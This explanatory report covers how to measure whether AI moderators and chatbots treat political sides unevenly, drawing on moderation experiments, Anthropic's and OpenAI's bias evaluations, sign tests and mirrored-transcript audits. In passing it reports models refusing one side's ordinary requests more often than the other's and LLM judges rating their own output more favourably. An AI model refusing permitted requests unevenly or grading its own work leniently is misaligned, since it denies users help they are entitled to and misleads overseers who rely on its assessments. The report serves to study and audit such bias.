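# Measuring partisan asymmetry in how AI moderators intervene in contested discussions

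## What an AI moderator does and where it can favour a side

An AI moderator is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that acts in a discussion between people. Some AI moderators enforce rules by warning participants or removing what they write. Others help the discussion along by inviting quiet members to speak, summarising, or drafting a statement that the whole group might accept. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* that computer scientists mostly use "moderation" for flagging and removing unwanted content, while social scientists use "facilitation" for something broader and more active. This report uses "moderator" for both jobs because one system can do both and can favour a side in either.

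Public bodies have begun to use such systems. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises the German foundation's work with the OECD and covers 50 cases of AI in citizen participation from 22 countries. Facilitation and moderation are two of the nine uses it lists, though chatbots, translation and comment analysis are more widespread so far.

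In a political discussion, people on each side have reason to ask whether the moderator treats them as it treats their opponents. A partisan asymmetry is a difference in how a moderator treats the sides. Such a difference is not necessarily unfair, because a moderator that warns one side more often may be biased, or that side may have been ruder.

In a hypothetical text chat, six Americans discuss whether their state should require voters to show photo identification at the polls. Ann, Bill and Carol support the requirement, mainly because they worry about fraud. Dan, Eve and Frank oppose it, mainly because some eligible voters have no suitable document. A side here means the people who hold one of the opposing positions on the issue. Sides do not always match parties, and Carol, for example, may well be a Democrat. An AI moderator follows the chat and can post messages, suggest rewordings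 and hide comments. These are all interventions, meaning anything the moderator does that affects a participant.

### The kinds of intervention

Before any of this, the system has to decide whether to act at all. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) describe how this works in a system they built for groups choosing a job candidate. The software checks the chat every ten seconds. When it finds a new message, GPT-5 scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a "devil's advocate" message that raises an alternative when the group seems to be agreeing too fast. If the highest score is above 70, a second call to GPT-5 writes the message. If somebody posts in the meantime, the software drops the draft and starts again. The task wasn't political, but in the voter-identification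 chat a lean could enter through any of those scores. If the model scored the need for a counterargument slightly higher whenever the supporters were winning the exchange, the system would send messages challenging them more often, and no single message would look wrong.

Invitations to speak are the mildest intervention. If Carol and Frank have both said nothing for five minutes and the moderator asks only Frank what he thinks, Frank's side, the opponents, gains a turn. The wording of an invitation can also favour a side, because "Frank, how do you see it?" is easier to answer than "Carol, do you have evidence for that?"

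It is harder to tell who gains when a moderator suggests rephrasing. Suppose Bill types that his opponents just want non-citizens to vote, and the moderator suggests he say instead that he worries about ineligible people voting. Dan types that his opponents just want to keep poor people at home, and the moderator lets it stand. The moderator could be said to favour Bill, because he now looks more reasonable, or Dan, because his message kept its force. The answer depends on how the other participants respond to politeness and to force, which can't be determined from the text of the messages alone.

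Summaries can favour a side through what they leave out, the order in which they present points, and the verbs they use to report them (Eve "points out", Ann "claims"). In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, nearly all participants in the groups with an AI moderator received at least one summary.

Some moderators add arguments to the discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes ArgumentBot, a program that joins ten-minute group discussions, asks whether participants have considered a particular argument, and gives a short explanation that the researchers wrote in advance. In some groups it appeared as an ordinary participant and in others as the moderator, with or without a label identifying it as AI. An outsider can check the prewritten explanations beforehand, but the argument is still chosen during the discussion. A rule that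 looks symmetrical, such as "add whatever the group has missed", can still help only one side. If Ann, Bill and Carol have already made all the usual points for identification laws while the opponents have been vague, the moderator will add only the opponents' arguments for the rest of the session.

Praise is an easily overlooked way for a moderator to favour a side. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked ten experts in computational social science and six language models whether excerpts from real discussions called for encouragement, discouragement or no intervention. Most of the experts usually chose no intervention. The models chose to intervene much more often, and tended towards encouragement. These were freely available models of at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the best systems of 2026, so the result may not hold for stronger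 models. If it does, AI moderators will have many chances to praise unevenly, for example by warmly thanking Eve for the story of her grandmother's lost birth certificate but not responding to Ann's story about a neighbour who voted twice.

Most people who complain of bias have warnings, corrections and removals in mind. Korre and colleagues report that human moderators tend to escalate informally from mild reminders to threats to disciplinary action. A moderator can therefore warn both sides equally often but still treat one more harshly, for example by starting with a threat for Bill and a mild reminder for Dan. Corrections of fact are difficult because one side may get more facts wrong, and people disagree about what neutrality then requires. *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026) analyses interviews with 32 Reddit moderators, who together oversaw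 123 communities. The moderators broadly shared the ideals of civility and rational argument, but they gave equal participation a lower priority than excluding people who act in "bad faith", meaning those who repeatedly refuse to make good a breach of the rules. An AI moderator that followed their example would have to judge who is acting in bad faith, and Ann and Dan are each likely to suspect the other.

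Finally, a moderator can draft the group's conclusions and set its agenda. In the procedure that *Beyond Moderation* tests, AI writes consensus statements for participants to vote on between rounds, then proposes a focus for the next round. Suppose all six participants agree that any identification card should be free. If the moderator then proposes "how to get free cards to everyone" as the next topic, the group will discuss how an identification requirement should work without having agreed that there should be one. This favours the requirement's supporters, even though everyone has had a fair chance to speak.

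### What human moderators have done to outcomes

This matters mainly because moderators can affect what people end up thinking, and the clearest experimental evidence for that comes from a study of human moderators. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) worked with the 107 students of an introductory politics course at Yale in autumn 2007. The students had to choose the course's requirements by a majority vote that bound the whole class. For the written work, they could choose either three short papers or one short paper and one long one. The researchers randomly divided the students in each section meeting into small groups, 24 in total and nearly all with four or five members, and gave each group a moderator who was introduced as a graduate student.

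They also decided at random whether that moderator would stay neutral or back one of the options. A moderator who backed an option read out a short scripted statement at the start, halfway through and at the end, and could nod or shake their head while the students talked. The scripts were mild. In one, the moderator pointed out that two good short papers might take less time than a single long one. The students did not know they were in a study. After fifteen minutes they voted by secret ballot.

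| Moderator | Students | Preferred the long-paper option beforehand | Voted for it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 (17%) |
| Backed three short papers | 34 | 4 | 1 (3%) |
| Backed the long-paper option | 32 | 4 | 12 (37.5%) |

Compared with the neutral groups, moderators who backed the short papers raised the vote for them by 14 percentage points, and moderators who backed the long paper raised its vote by 20.5. In the neutral groups, 83 percent had already voted for short papers, which left at most 17 points to gain in that direction, a limit Spada and Vreeland note. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that the script for the long paper was more persuasive. When Spada and Vreeland took the students' earlier preferences into account, they could no longer distinguish the effect of backing short papers from chance, but the effect of backing the long paper held up in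 every version of the analysis.

The estimates are also rough. The 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of effects compatible with the data, run from just above zero to 28 percentage points for the short papers and to 41 for the long one. They should probably be wider, because the calculation treats the students as independent when they had just spent 15 minutes persuading one another. A second vote, on exams, showed a similar pattern. In neutral groups, 46 of 49 students chose a midterm plus a final, but only 20 of 27 did so where the moderator backed a single cumulative exam, a drop of 19.8 points. Moderators that backed the more popular midterm and final had no detectable effect. The researchers put less weight on this vote because the first discussion may have influenced it.

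Each script combined an endorsement with an argument, so the experiment cannot show whether students deferred to the moderator or were persuaded by the argument. This matters for AI moderators because a rule against stating opinions would stop the endorsements but not necessarily the arguments. Spada and Vreeland suspect that the effect is larger in many real settings than in their experiment. Their moderators complained of feeling paralysed by the script, whereas one of the two researchers had watched moderators of budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, warn that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects.

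*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) describes a larger study in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa, where citizens met in groups to discuss national economic priorities. The organisers chose the discussion leaders at random from civil society leaders and public officials, and assigned some of them to more than one group, so the researchers could compare the outcomes of groups with the same leader. According to Spada and Vreeland, differences between leaders explained over a third of the variation in outcomes, and opinions moved towards the leaders' own preferences. Those preferences were unscripted, and the researchers recorded them only a week after the meetings, so the groups may also have influenced the leaders.

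Other studies have found no such effect. *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* reports on a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters who discussed how to use the country's new gas reserves. Their views shifted, but there was no evidence that the facilitators caused the shift. An earlier experiment, which Spada and Vreeland cite against their own thesis, compared active with passive moderators and found no robust difference in participants' policy views, though those moderators did not share their opinions. None of this research set one political party against another, and most of it took place outside the United States or on a single American campus.

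A moderator who leans to one side can therefore move a group, at least sometimes. Spada and Vreeland's proposed remedies include assigning moderators at random and using teams of moderators with different views, so that their biases cancel out. This works when the moderators lean in different directions, but if a single AI model moderates ten thousand discussions, any lean it has is the same in all of them. Researchers have since begun to test directly whether live AI moderators steer discussions.

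### Treatment, effect and perceived fairness

An asymmetry can lie in how the moderator treats the participants, in how its interventions affect opinions or decisions, or in how fair the participants feel it was. The evidence suggests that it is unsafe to treat any one of these as a sign of the others.

Whatever the moderator's script, Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned some of their groups a rule that treated all participants alike. Everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice, and the moderator enforced a time limit. In the first discussion, the rule still moved votes towards the less popular option by about 17 points, nearly as much as a moderator openly arguing for it. In the second discussion, where the minority was tiny, it had no clear effect. In the voter-identification chat, if Ann and Bill have been doing most of the talking, the same rule cuts the supporters'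 words more than the opponents'. Conversely, a moderator can warn only supporters all evening without changing the opinions of any of the six participants.

Participants' perceptions can differ from both. No Yale student objected to the process, in the anonymous evaluations or in person, although two kinds of moderator had pushed them in opposite directions. Each student saw at most one moderator on each question, and so had nothing to compare it with. Participants in an ordinary online discussion are in the same position.

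Córdova and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with equal effects but unequal ratings. They randomly assigned 138 groups of three to have no moderator, an AI moderator that wrote to the whole group, or one that wrote to each member privately. The task had a correct answer. Without a moderator, 15 of 46 groups agreed on it, and with each kind of AI moderator, 26 of 46 did. But participants rated the public version higher on all eight survey questions, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. Some of those who got private messages disliked that each member was told something different. The questions were about usefulness and collaboration, not political fairness, so the result applies here only by analogy. Still, Ann might well object if she learned that the moderator had been writing to Dan privately.

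The perceived-fairness gap is the difference in how fair the two sides rate the same moderator. It can appear even when the moderator treats both sides equally, for instance when Bill and Eve each receive one justified correction and only Bill resents it. It may be impossible for a moderator to close every gap at once. Alnemr and Niemeyer argue in *Online Deliberation with the Neutral, Unbiased and Artificial Facilitator* that neither human nor artificial facilitators can be neutral.

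### Which messages called for an intervention

Counting a moderator's interventions against each side can reveal unequal treatment only if one also knows how often each side's messages called for intervention. Suppose the moderator's job is to warn people who insult others, and it has warned the supporters more often. It may still have treated both sides equally if the supporters insulted others more often. A side's base rate is the share of its messages that call for an intervention. If the supporters write twenty messages and two contain insults, their base rate is two in twenty. There is no reason to expect the two sides' base rates to match. Puschmann (2026), in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, examined 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on the platform X and found more frequent incivility among ordinary users than among public speakers. Those groups differ in their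 public role rather than their politics, but opposing sides can also differ in how often they are uncivil.

A moderator can then make two kinds of error. Its catch rate is the share of messages needing an intervention that receive one. If Dan posts two insults and the moderator warns him about only one, it has caught one of two. Its false alarm rate is the share of messages needing no intervention that receive one. If Eve writes that the law would prevent her mother from voting, and the moderator tells her to keep it civil, that intervention is a false alarm. A moderator could favour the opponents by missing Dan's insults or by scolding Bill for mere bluntness, and a count of warnings alone would not distinguish the two.

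To apply any of these terms, someone must first decide, independently of the moderator, which messages deserved a warning. That judgement is the reference label. For example, three people who cannot see what the moderator did might read Eve's message and mark it "no warning needed". Tsirmpas and colleagues found three standards for such labels in earlier research: an intervention is due when the discussion would otherwise escalate, when a professional facilitator would have stepped in, or when observers agree that one is necessary. The same message can get different labels under different standards.

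People can disagree even when they apply the same standard. On some excerpts in the survey by Tsirmpas and colleagues, half the experts wanted to encourage the speakers and half wanted to rein them in, possibly because they were focusing on different messages in the same exchange. On another 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the majority of the language models. In the five most extreme of these, people were mostly telling stories, and the models seem to have treated a neutral conversation as a reason for praise. These are false alarms if the experts' labels are the reference, but if the models' labels are, the experts missed a chance to encourage someone.

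Expert labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's responses. For example, a researcher could give the judge the moderator's summary of the voter-identification chat and ask whether it includes both Ann's main point and Eve's. Models can also label the participants' messages, which is how Puschmann labelled 64,223 comments. But the judge may have the same bias as the moderator, especially if both are versions of the same model. Both would then classify Bill as rude and Dan as merely forceful, and the audit would not detect the bias.

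## Paired-prompt audits: asking for the same thing from opposite sides

In a paired-prompt audit, the auditor sends the same model two requests that differ only in political direction, then compares the responses. This method needs no reference labels because the auditor only has to judge whether one side got a better answer than the other, without defining a perfect answer.

An auditor might ask a model for a persuasive essay arguing that states should require photo identification at the polls. In a separate conversation, so that the first request can't influence the second, the auditor asks for an essay arguing that they should not. Suppose the model supports the first essay with survey figures and examples from other countries, but opens the second with a warning that people disagree and then gives four bullet points. The auditor, or an LLM judge, marks the pair as uneven, in favour of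 the requirement's supporters. One uneven pair could be an accident, so the auditor repeats the test with other topics and other kinds of request, and reports what share of the pairs were even.

### How Anthropic scores a pair

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had run a manual version of this test since February 2025. That November, as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025), the company automated the test and released the prompts and grading instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics from current US politics. Each topic appears in nine types of task, including arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story with a political point and evaluating evidence.

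Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the LLM judge and graded three things. The main one, even-handedness, is whether the two responses are similarly helpful. Helpfulness depends on the task, according to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes that accompany the code. The judge looks at evidence and persuasiveness in an argument, originality and craft in a story, and coverage, clarity and accuracy in an explanation. The second, opposing perspectives, is how much a response hedges or acknowledges counterarguments, on a scale from 1 to 5. The third, refusals, is graded on a similar scale from full compliance to unhelpful refusal.

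For even-handedness, the judge chooses between A (the first response is better), B (the second is better) and C (they are similarly helpful). A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word before it writes one, and Anthropic uses the judge's probability for "C" rather than the letter it writes. A pair counts as even if that probability is above 0.5, and the score is the percentage of pairs that pass. For hedging and refusals, Anthropic adds the probabilities of the two highest grades for each response, averages the two totals, and applies the same cut-off.

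The cut-off can hide a small but constant lean. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.05 and C 0.65, the pair counts as even. If all 1,350 pairs looked like this, the model would score 100 percent, even though the judge favoured the same side's response every time. Averaging the difference between the probabilities of A and B would reveal the lean, which here is 0.25 towards A. But these probabilities measure the judge's confidence, not how much better one response is, so an auditor who found such a lean would still have to read the responses.

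Averaging over the pair also hides differences between the two sides. A refusal rate of 5 percent does not show whose requests the model refused. An average hedging rate has the same problem, which matters a lot because an essay full of "however" is less useful to the person who asked for it than one without.

### The scores so far

The table gives the even-handedness scores from Anthropic's first automated run and two scores from its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published that September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model with different safeguards. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

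| Model | Tested | System prompt | Pairs judged even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | November 2025 | Its own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | Its own | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | Its own | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | November 2025 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | November 2025 | Its own | 66% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | None | 94.9% |
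| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | None | 98.3% |

The 2025 ranking partly reflects differences in system prompts. Claude's told it to be even-handed about politics, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic notes that such prompts can noticeably change the results. This matters when using the scores to choose a moderator, because whoever sets up the moderator writes its system prompt, and a score obtained with a different prompt, or with none, may not apply.

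On the other two measures, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 34 percent for Grok 4 and 31 percent for Llama 4. Llama 4 refused most often (9 percent), and Grok 4 almost never refused.

Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to about 23 of the 1,350, and refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The improvement came mostly from funny stories with a political point and from requests to convince the user of something. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2025 because Anthropic updates the evaluation between releases, which shifts older models' scores.

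More recent models may score higher still. According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic reported 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The site did not find the number of pairs, the judge or the margin of error for that run on the Anthropic pages it checked. It also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of its own, with two judges from other companies. One judged Sonnet even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku on 34, and the other judged each model even-handed on 35. With so few pairs, the margins of error extend as low as 82 percent, so the results are compatible with a 99 percent score but can't confirm it.

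### Why the score needs a direction

Suppose an auditor tests a model on 200 pairs of prompts. The two responses are equally good in 176 pairs, the right-leaning request gets the worse response in 18, and the left-leaning request gets the worse response in 6. A second model also has 176 even pairs, but its other 24 split 12 each way.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | 176 | 176 |
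| Right-leaning request treated worse | 18 | 12 |
| Left-leaning request treated worse | 6 | 12 |
| Score | 88% | 88% |
| Exact sign test | p ≈ 0.023 | p = 1 |

Both models score 88 percent, but the first seems to lean while the second is merely erratic. The auditor uses a sign test to check whether the lean could be luck. This means ignoring the even pairs and treating each of the 24 uneven ones as a coin toss, assuming that a model with no lean would disfavour each side with probability one half. The chance of 6 or fewer heads in 24 tosses is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(24,0) to C(24,6) divided by 2^24, or 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.0113. A lean to the other side would have been just as noteworthy, so the auditor doubles this and gets p ≈ 0.023. A model with no lean would produce a split at least this lopsided about once in 44 audits.

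The auditor should also report the size of the lean. Model 1 treated the right worse in 9 percent of all pairs and the left worse in 3 percent, a net difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1 to 11). The percentages in Anthropic's results don't show this, although the judge's choice between A and B already records which side was treated worse in every uneven pair.

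The sign test assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs on the same topic may not be. In a design like Anthropic's, each topic supplies nine pairs, so if the model handles just two topics badly, they could account for all 18 pairs in which the right did worse. The auditor would then have evidence about those two topics, not about a general lean. It is safer to work out a net direction for each topic first and then apply the test to those directions.

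When a model scores high, it has few uneven pairs, which makes it harder to establish which way it leans. Mythos 5.1 had 23, so the split would have to be at least 17 to 6 for the sign test to give a p-value below 0.05. The audit could therefore miss a real lean in the remaining failures. To detect it, an auditor would need harder prompts, on which the model fails more often.

### Grading each response on its own

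A month before Anthropic's release, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) took another approach, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: emotionally charged liberal, calm liberal, neutral, calm conservative, and emotionally charged conservative. In the charged liberal question on immigration, the user accuses the government of "racist border militarization" while children die. The charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

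The LLM judge, GPT-5 thinking, grades each response for five kinds of bias without comparing it to any other response. A response can dismiss the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes. It can also amplify the user's slant, present a political opinion as the model's own, cover only one side when the user didn't ask for that, or refuse to engage without good reason. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

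The two methods detect different faults. A model that tells every user they are right might praise a supporter of voter identification for caring about honest elections and an opponent for caring about the poor. The two answers look equally helpful in a paired comparison, but OpenAI's judge would mark both down for amplifying the user's slant. The weakness of OpenAI's method is that the judge needs a standard for an unbiased answer, which pairing was supposed to avoid. OpenAI wrote reference answers to help develop that standard, and even those do not score zero for bias under the finished rules.

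GPT-5 scored about 30 percent better than earlier models. Among those, o3 had the worst score, 0.138, and GPT-4o had 0.107. The models showed little or no bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions. On charged questions they showed moderate bias, most often by voicing opinions, covering only one side or escalating. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

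That last result shows a partisan difference, but it is hard to interpret because the questions are not mirror images. One of the immigration questions mentions racism and dying children, while the other mentions invasion and asks why the government doesn't use the military. If the liberal questions are more provocative, a model with no partisan lean would still do worse on them. OpenAI could test this by having people from both sides rate how heated each question is, then comparing only questions with similar ratings.

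OpenAI also applied its judge to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses show any political bias. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 percent of US conversations on the company's chat service touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar, 0.01 percent of all responses would be about 0.17 percent of the political ones. That is still very low, but a moderator of political discussions deals almost entirely with political messages, many of them more heated than what people type to a chatbot alone.

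### Whether the two requests are really alike

A paired audit depends on the two requests being equivalent. "Argue that states should require photo identification" and "argue that they should not" are nearly so, but many topics don't allow such a close match. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompting languages, had 11 models write texts for and against positions on 14 topics, including gender, crime and democracy. Writing an editorial critical of democracy is a different task from writing one in its defence. The arguments differ in number, in quality and in how often the model has seen them, so a model with no political preference might still write a weaker text for one side.

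One audit graded 12,318 pairs of opposing texts with an adapted version of Anthropic's instructions and found that 14.5 percent were uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, between 60 and 75 percent of pairs were even, compared with more than 82 percent on every other topic. When a pair was uneven, the text in favour was better 11.5 times as often as the text against, and it was better more often in all 11 models.

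A text counts as "in favour" if it supports whatever the prompt named, whether that is "environmental policies" or "defense operations", so this ratio does not by itself show a left-wing lean. It may partly reflect a general tendency to avoid arguing against things.

The order of the texts could also explain the ratio. The judge always saw the supporting text first, and *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) lists response order among the known influences on LLM judges. A slight preference for the first text would push the ratio in the same direction. Order probably isn't the full explanation, because the models also hedged the opposing texts more, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and refused to write them 2.86 times as often, and neither measure involves comparing two texts. An auditor can rule out the effect of order by having the judge grade every pair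 twice, with the responses swapped the second time.

Han's own study deals with a related difficulty, that two explanations can differ for a good reason. It covers how models explain conflicts: whose behaviour they attribute to circumstances, whom they hold responsible, and whose complaint they treat as reasonable. In a summary of the voter-identification chat, a moderator could write that Frank is angry because people have long been kept from the polls, and that Ann is worried because of what she has seen online. Both explanations are polite, but the first makes Frank's view sound well founded and the second makes Ann's sound mistaken.

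To find out what causes such differences, Han asks about each situation in several forms. The first changes only the group, for example by describing either a Black or a White employee whom colleagues repeatedly interrupt in meetings. The second replaces the groups with roles, such as a person whose authority colleagues often contest and one whose authority they accept without question. The third restores the groups and adds explicit evidence for or against the explanation. If the responses differ only in the first form, the model was probably reacting to the group label. If they still differ in the second, the model may be responding to something in the situation itself.

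Han built 32 sets of prompts this way. For GPT-5.1, 12 of the 32 differences that appeared in the first form looked less stable once Han considered the other forms, and for GPT-5-mini 11 did. An audit that only swapped labels would therefore have overstated about a third of its findings. Han says this is not an audit of political ideology, and most of the groups are not political, so the proportion could be quite different for partisan disputes. The procedure would still transfer easily, since an auditor could describe a dispute between "people who want a stricter rule" and "people who want a looser one" without saying what the rule is about.

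Even when two requests mirror each other, their wording and language can affect the result. Amayuelas and colleagues also had each model write neutral texts in 16 languages, and measured where these fell between the model's own texts for and against. Prompting language accounted for 62 percent of the variation that followed a consistent pattern, and the choice of model for only 12 percent. Languages did not lean the same way across topics. Portuguese and Chinese, for example, were far apart on public transport, but on other topics they were closer together or their positions were reversed. The language effect might come partly from the translations, since the team had only one set. Still, an audit in English is weak evidence about a moderator whose participants write in Spanish.

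The consistent pattern also accounted for only 12 percent of the total variation. The rest was variation among texts that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, but from differently worded prompts. The team attributes this variation mainly to wording because it remained when they removed the randomness from the models' output, although another of their estimates is that the prompts explain at most 45 percent of it. Either way, one pair of prompts is weak evidence of how a model treats a topic.

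### Calm requests and single turns

Anthropic's prompts read like assignments, such as writing an essay or evaluating evidence. People in political discussions often exaggerate, get sarcastic and make accusations, and OpenAI's results suggest that bias appears in response to this kind of language. A moderator's score on calm prompts may therefore understate its bias when it deals with angry people.

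Both companies also test only single responses to single prompts. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its evaluation, and results in the September 2026 system card suggest this limitation may matter. When Anthropic sent Mythos 5.1 single harmful requests about elections, without a system prompt, the model handled 99.67 percent of them safely. In longer conversations about elections, it responded appropriately in 90 percent. For suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 scored 99.3 percent on single requests and 60 percent in longer conversations. Anthropic designed the longer conversations to be difficult and judged them by different criteria, so length alone doesn't explain the drop, and neither test measures whether a model treats two sides evenly. Still, a model that passes 98 percent of single-turn pairs may do worse forty messages into an argument.

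Another concern is that the prompts are public, so any company can now train its models on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs or on very similar ones. Models can also change their stance depending on who the user appears to be, which Han mentions as a reason not to treat any single response as evidence of a stable trait.

### When the judges disagree

Anthropic graded its Claude models with another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, which might favor answers like its own. To check for this bias, Anthropic also had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 grade the responses to 250 of the prompts. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94 percent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85 percent.

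Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs are even. If two judges each call nine pairs in ten even and choose them at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.55, usually considered moderate, for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 for the two Claude models. If the human graders also called about nine pairs in ten even, their 85 percent agreement was barely better than chance. That would mean people applying these rules do not reliably agree on which pairs are uneven, and the models' greater consistency would not prove their judgments right.

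Anthropic also compared the overall scores that the judges gave each model. For even-handedness, the correlation between Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's scores was 0.86, but it is based on six models, one of which, Llama 4, scored far below the rest. The two judges also differed most on Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, staff who read the responses found that Claude marked pairs as uneven when one response was polite but never did what the user had asked, or when one side's argument was clearly weaker, while GPT-5 sometimes passed such pairs.

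Amayuelas and colleagues ran into the same problem with newer models. Before choosing a judge, they had three candidates grade the same 2,419 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9 percent of them even, and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2 percent even. Nearly all of the gap came from 258 pairs in which Gemini rated the model as more willing to help the supporting side and GPT-5.4-mini rated the two responses as equal. The researchers checked 12 of these pairs by hand against the grading rules, each from a different combination of language and topic, and agreed with Gemini on 11. In those pairs, the response to the opposing request typically answered a different question, listed the arguments only to rebut each one, or wrapped them in disclaimers. GPT-5.4-mini had rated the pairs even because both responses contained plenty of text.

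Based on these twelve cases alone, Gemini could be right in anywhere from about 62 percent to nearly all such disputes. The researchers reviewed the cases themselves and looked only at disagreements, so they would have missed errors that both judges shared. They treat the figure of 14.5 percent uneven pairs as specific to their judge, and put more trust in the findings that held for all three judges about which topics were worst and which side got the better text.

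The same comparison directly tests whether judges favour their own output, since each of the three candidates had also written some of the texts. Command-A, from the Canadian company Cohere, rated its own pairs as even 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did. For Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was under half a point and indistinguishable from zero. Self-preference is evidently a risk with some judges but not all, and an auditor can measure it for a particular judge by adding two judges from other companies. Anthropic's check with GPT-5 partly does this for Sonnet 4.5 but doesn't cover the judges in later runs, and the September 2026 system card identifies its judge only as "a Claude grader".

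Changing the judge's instructions can affect the results as much as changing the judge. Han scored the same GPT-5.1 responses in three ways. Under an older scoring method, the responses differed most when Han swapped only the group labels, with an average difference of 0.94. A method based on specific features of the explanation put that figure at 0.66 and found larger differences where the prompts described roles. A direct comparison of the two responses gave 0.34. A second reader reviewed 20 cases. Eight readings held up, six did not, and in the other six the score did not capture what made the explanations different, for example that the model had turned vague for both groups. Ordinary users may see things differently. Andy Hall, a researcher quoted by Stanford's business school, suspects that a just-the-facts tone could itself come across as biased.

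### Mirroring a whole discussion

The audits described so far test how a model answers requests, but a moderator mostly acts without being asked, and its most important decision is often whether to intervene. An auditor can apply the paired method to a moderator by mirroring an entire transcript, so that each side does what the other did in the original.

The auditor starts with a real or invented discussion and labels each message by type, such as personal story, cited figure, question or accusation. To make the mirrored version, the auditor keeps the order, timing and approximate length of the messages but replaces each supporter's message with an opponent's message of the same type, with content that fits the opponent's position. People from both sides should then check that the paired messages are equally strong, because the writer may not notice that one accusation is nastier than its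 counterpart.

Suppose that in the original chat Bill makes his accusation about non-citizens voting, and two messages later Dan retaliates with his about keeping poor people at home. The moderator warns only Bill. There are at least two explanations. The moderator may be harder on supporters, or it may warn whoever starts and be more lenient with whoever retaliates. In the mirrored version, Dan makes his accusation first and Bill retaliates. If the moderator now warns only Dan, it is treating the sides alike, even if one disagrees with its rule. If it warns Bill again, its decision depends on the side. A single-request test could only have asked the model to judge the two accusations separately, and it might well have judged them equally rude.

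The method also covers interventions that don't respond to a single request. It can test whether the moderator invites Carol to speak when she has been silent in the original, and Frank when he has been silent in the mirrored version, and whether it does so equally soon. It can also test whether a moderator that supplies the arguments vague opponents missed does the same for equally vague supporters. Some patterns exist only over a series of messages. For example, a moderator may become harsher as a discussion goes on, and start threatening one side after its second offence but the other only after its fourth.

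The auditor should also look at near misses, if the system records them. A moderator that acts only on scores above 70, like the one Córdova and colleagues built, would withhold a nudge to Carol that scored 68 but send the mirrored nudge to Frank if it scored 72. One such case means little, but a four-point gap that recurs in most transcripts would be a lean, and the auditor could see it in the scores before it produced many visible differences.

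Since a model can respond differently to the same input, the auditor has to run each version several times. In a small test, The Stochastic Parrot asked GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, for Republican and Democratic versions of an email to a neighbour, ten times each. The model declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic one once. If it were equally likely to decline either version, a gap this large would arise about one time in fifty. But an auditor who had asked for each version only once could easily have seen the model write both emails or refuse both.

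The sign test works here as before, with one pair of transcripts as the unit. If the moderator treats both sides alike in 30 of 40 pairs, is harsher on the supporters in 9 and is harsher on the opponents in 1, the p-value for the 9-to-1 split is about 0.021. Counting every warning separately would produce a misleadingly small p-value, because warnings in the same discussion often have the same cause.

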